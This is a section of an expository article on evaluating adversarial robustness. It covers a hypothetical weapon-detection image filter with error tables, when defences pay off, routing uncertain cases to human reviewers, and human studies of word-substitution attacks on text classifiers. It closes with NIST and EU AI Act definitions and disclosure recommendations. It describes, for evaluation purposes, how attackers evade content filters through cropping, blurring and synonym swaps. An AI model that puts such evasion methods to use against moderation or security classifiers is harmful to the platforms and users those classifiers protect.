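In a hypothetical example, a platform wants a filter that labels pictures "weapon" or "harmless". Its developers train one version at a small radius and another at a large radius, then test both on 10,000 altered images. People still see the original content in 9,000 of these, of which 5,000 are harmless and 4,000 show a weapon. The other 1,000 were harmless before they were altered, but people now see a weapon in them.

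| | Small radius | Large radius |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures still harmless, passed (of 5,000) | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Pictures still showing a weapon, flagged (of 4,000) | 3,200 | 3,400 |
| Pictures newly showing a weapon, flagged (of 1,000) | 700 | 200 |
| **Score by original labels** | **75%** | **86%** |
| **Score by human labels** | **79%** | **80%** |
| Weapons missed, by human labels | 1,100 | 1,400 |
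| False alarms, by human labels | 1,000 | 600 |

The large-radius filter scores 11 points higher than the other filter on the original labels. Six of those points come from correctly classifying more pictures whose content has not changed, and the other five come from passing 500 more pictures in which people now see a weapon. On the human labels, the two filters score almost the same.

Which filter is better depends on how bad a missed weapon is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the large-radius filter is slightly better, with 2,000 errors against 2,100. If a missed weapon is five times as bad, the large-radius filter's errors are equivalent to 7,600 false alarms and the small-radius filter's to 6,500. The small-radius filter is better whenever a missed weapon is more than one and a third times as bad as a false alarm.

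Which filter misses fewer weapons also depends on the mix of images. If the test had included fewer than 400 pictures altered to show a weapon, and the filters' error rates had stayed the same, the large-radius filter would have missed fewer weapons and raised fewer false alarms. But a platform may receive a different mix, and attackers who learn that a filter overlooks added weapons can send more of these pictures.

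Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNIST networks. Results for photographs are mixed, so a platform would have to test its own filters before assuming that a larger radius has this effect.

### How often attackers appear

A defence that lowers clean accuracy is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. Suppose it loses *a* points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *b* points on attacked ones. If every error costs the same, it raises overall accuracy when the share of attacked inputs is greater than

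$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended network beats an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks. When the CIFAR-10 leader is compared with the ordinary classifier that has 94.78% clean accuracy, *a* is 1.10 and *b* is 73.71, so the threshold is about 1.5%. This calculation assumes that attackers stay inside the norm ball and that the original label is always right. If they use rotations or add new content instead, *b* could be much smaller or even negative.

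### Sending unsure images to people

A filter can refer uncertain cases to human reviewers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missed weapon counts as a loss of 5, a false alarm as 1 and a human review as 0.5, and that reviewers are always right. If the filter gives a picture a 30% probability of showing a weapon, the expected loss is 1.5 for passing it, 0.7 for blocking it and 0.5 for reviewing it, so review is the best choice. With these losses, the platform should pass pictures with a probability below 10%, send those between 10% and 50% to reviewers, and block those above 50%.

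Sending uncertain pictures to a human reviewer works only if the filter's probabilities are reliable. As Brown and colleagues note, networks often assign high confidence to obvious mistakes. If an attack lowers the probability for a real weapon to 2%, the filter passes the picture without review. An invariance failure can also escape review, because the filter's confidence may be as high as it was for the original picture.

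Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. The detector sends pages it is unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of a computer search for the best change. Review can therefore catch some attacks, but these figures don't include pages that the detector confidently misjudged.

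Reviewers also need access to whatever determines the correct answer. A moderator can look at the picture, but a malware analyst has to examine what the file does, and someone checking an identity may need evidence beyond the photograph. For less serious decisions, the system can ask its user. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that asks before sending a private message when it is unsure who should receive it.

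Gilmer and colleagues also point to defences outside the classifier. A website can let users report banned pictures and block an account after its first attempt to upload one. These measures may make an imperfect filter good enough, because they limit the harm from a mistake and the number of tries an attacker gets.

### When an edit changes the meaning of a text

The same question about labels applies to text classifiers, but readers can see every change to a text. Researchers often attack a classifier by replacing words with apparent synonyms until its output changes, and measure the size of the attack by the number of words replaced.

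*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows that small word changes can alter a review's meaning a great deal or hardly at all. Changing "film" to "films" in a negative review made a classifier call it positive, although the opinion was the same. In another review, an attack changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and a reader might well do the same.

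Morris and colleagues asked people whether attacks that replace words in a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable. They then made TextFooler stricter by requiring the replacement words and the resulting sentences to be more similar to the originals, and by adding a grammar check.

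| Reviews | Meaning preserved, before | Meaning preserved, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Much of the original success therefore depended on loose limits. But the stricter limits may also rule out harmless replacements, so some of the attacks that now fail may have preserved the meaning.

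A change of meaning also differs from a change of label, since a review can become less clear and remain negative. Morris and colleagues give an example in which the label changes but the meaning doesn't. If a classifier separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct label.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested whether people still give altered reviews their original labels. In the study, 378 people judged more than 3,000 original and altered reviews. Nine attacks produced the altered reviews. Each person labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews as positive or negative, and never saw both versions of the same review in that part of the study. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones.

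How often people still gave the original label varied widely by attack. They did so 87.5% of the time for IGA and 85.9% for TextFooler, neither reliably different from the rate for unaltered reviews, but 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. Participants could not answer "can't tell", so these figures don't show how many reviews now clearly fit the opposite label and how many had become confusing.

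Every altered review had changed the classifier's answer, and there were only two possible labels. So when people rejected the original label, as they did 28% of the time, they agreed with the classifier that the attack had supposedly fooled. People would have rejected some of these labels without an attack, since they also rejected 11% of the original labels on unaltered reviews.

TextFooler's results in the two studies suggest that people often give the altered text the same label even when they doubt that it means the same thing. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also found that people tended to disagree that replacement words preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. That is a reason to doubt that the attacks produce paraphrases, but the classifier's answer is still wrong unless the correct label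 has changed.

Papers that introduce attacks sometimes include their own checks of whether the altered text keeps its original label. In *TextHacker* (2022), 20 volunteers labelled altered versions of 20 short film reviews. They gave the original label 84.5% of the time for the new attack, compared with 79.0% and 81.5% for two rival attacks. With only 20 reviews, such small differences are weak evidence of which attack preserves labels best.

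An attack that usually preserves the correct label of a text can still reverse it in some cases. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which the IGA attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". To check labels on a larger scale, the project had five people rate each of 5,581 altered texts for sentiment or toxicity. A researcher who needs the correct label for a particular text has to collect ratings of that text, because an attack's average rate of preserving labels doesn't show which texts are exceptions.

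### Whose label official definitions use

The NIST catalogue's glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. It doesn't specify who decides what counts as misclassification. The main text assumes that people still recognise the original class, but gives no guidance for testing when they don't. Vassilev and colleagues say that an attack on text must preserve its meaning, and that an attack in cybersecurity must obey the application's constraints.

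The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. The European Commission's *Article 15* page describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", without defining a mistake. This wording is broader than the NIST glossary's because it also covers an image an attacker makes from scratch. Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". If someone adds a gun to a picture and a filter starts flagging it, the filter's output has changed, but it is hard to call that a vulnerability.

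These rules apply only to high-risk AI systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include remote biometric identification, exam scoring and safety components in transport. The law firm Garrigues reports that the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses in areas such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

The Act also uses "robustness" differently from most research. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the Act's robustness requirement concerns accidental errors and faults, while its cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate attacks. A high score on RobustBench is therefore evidence about what the Act calls cybersecurity.

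Technical standards will supply the details. Nolte and colleagues explain that a company following an approved standard is presumed to comply with the Act. If such a standard adopted robust accuracy without saying how to label altered images, companies could have a legal incentive to keep the original label even when it is wrong for the task.

### What a robustness report should disclose

Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to describe a realistic attacker, the inputs they expect and the cost of each error. Evidence about human labels adds further requirements. A developer who publishes a robustness score should disclose:

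- **The standard for a right answer.** This may be what viewers see, what a file does or what is physically there. If people supply the labels, the report should say how many judged each input, how long they had and whether they could answer "can't tell".
- **The attacker's limits.** These include the starting input, the permitted changes, what the attacker knows about the classifier and how many attempts are possible. A norm and radius are enough for a mathematical test, but a claim about security also needs a real case that fits them.
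- **Separate error counts.** Sensitivity failures, invariance failures and inputs without a clear label should each have their own figure, alongside clean accuracy. The figure for invariance failures should come from a search designed to find them.
- **The costs and the expected share of attacks.** Readers can then recalculate which classifier suits their own use, as in the moderation example.
- **Every abstention.** The report should say how many ordinary and attacked inputs the classifier declined to label, who reviewed them and how often the reviewers were right.
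- **The attacks tried.** These should include simple ones, such as cropping and ordinary test images, and at least one kind of change that the developers did not use in training. If the classifier scores higher against an attacker with strictly more freedom, the test has missed something, because that attacker could have copied the weaker one.
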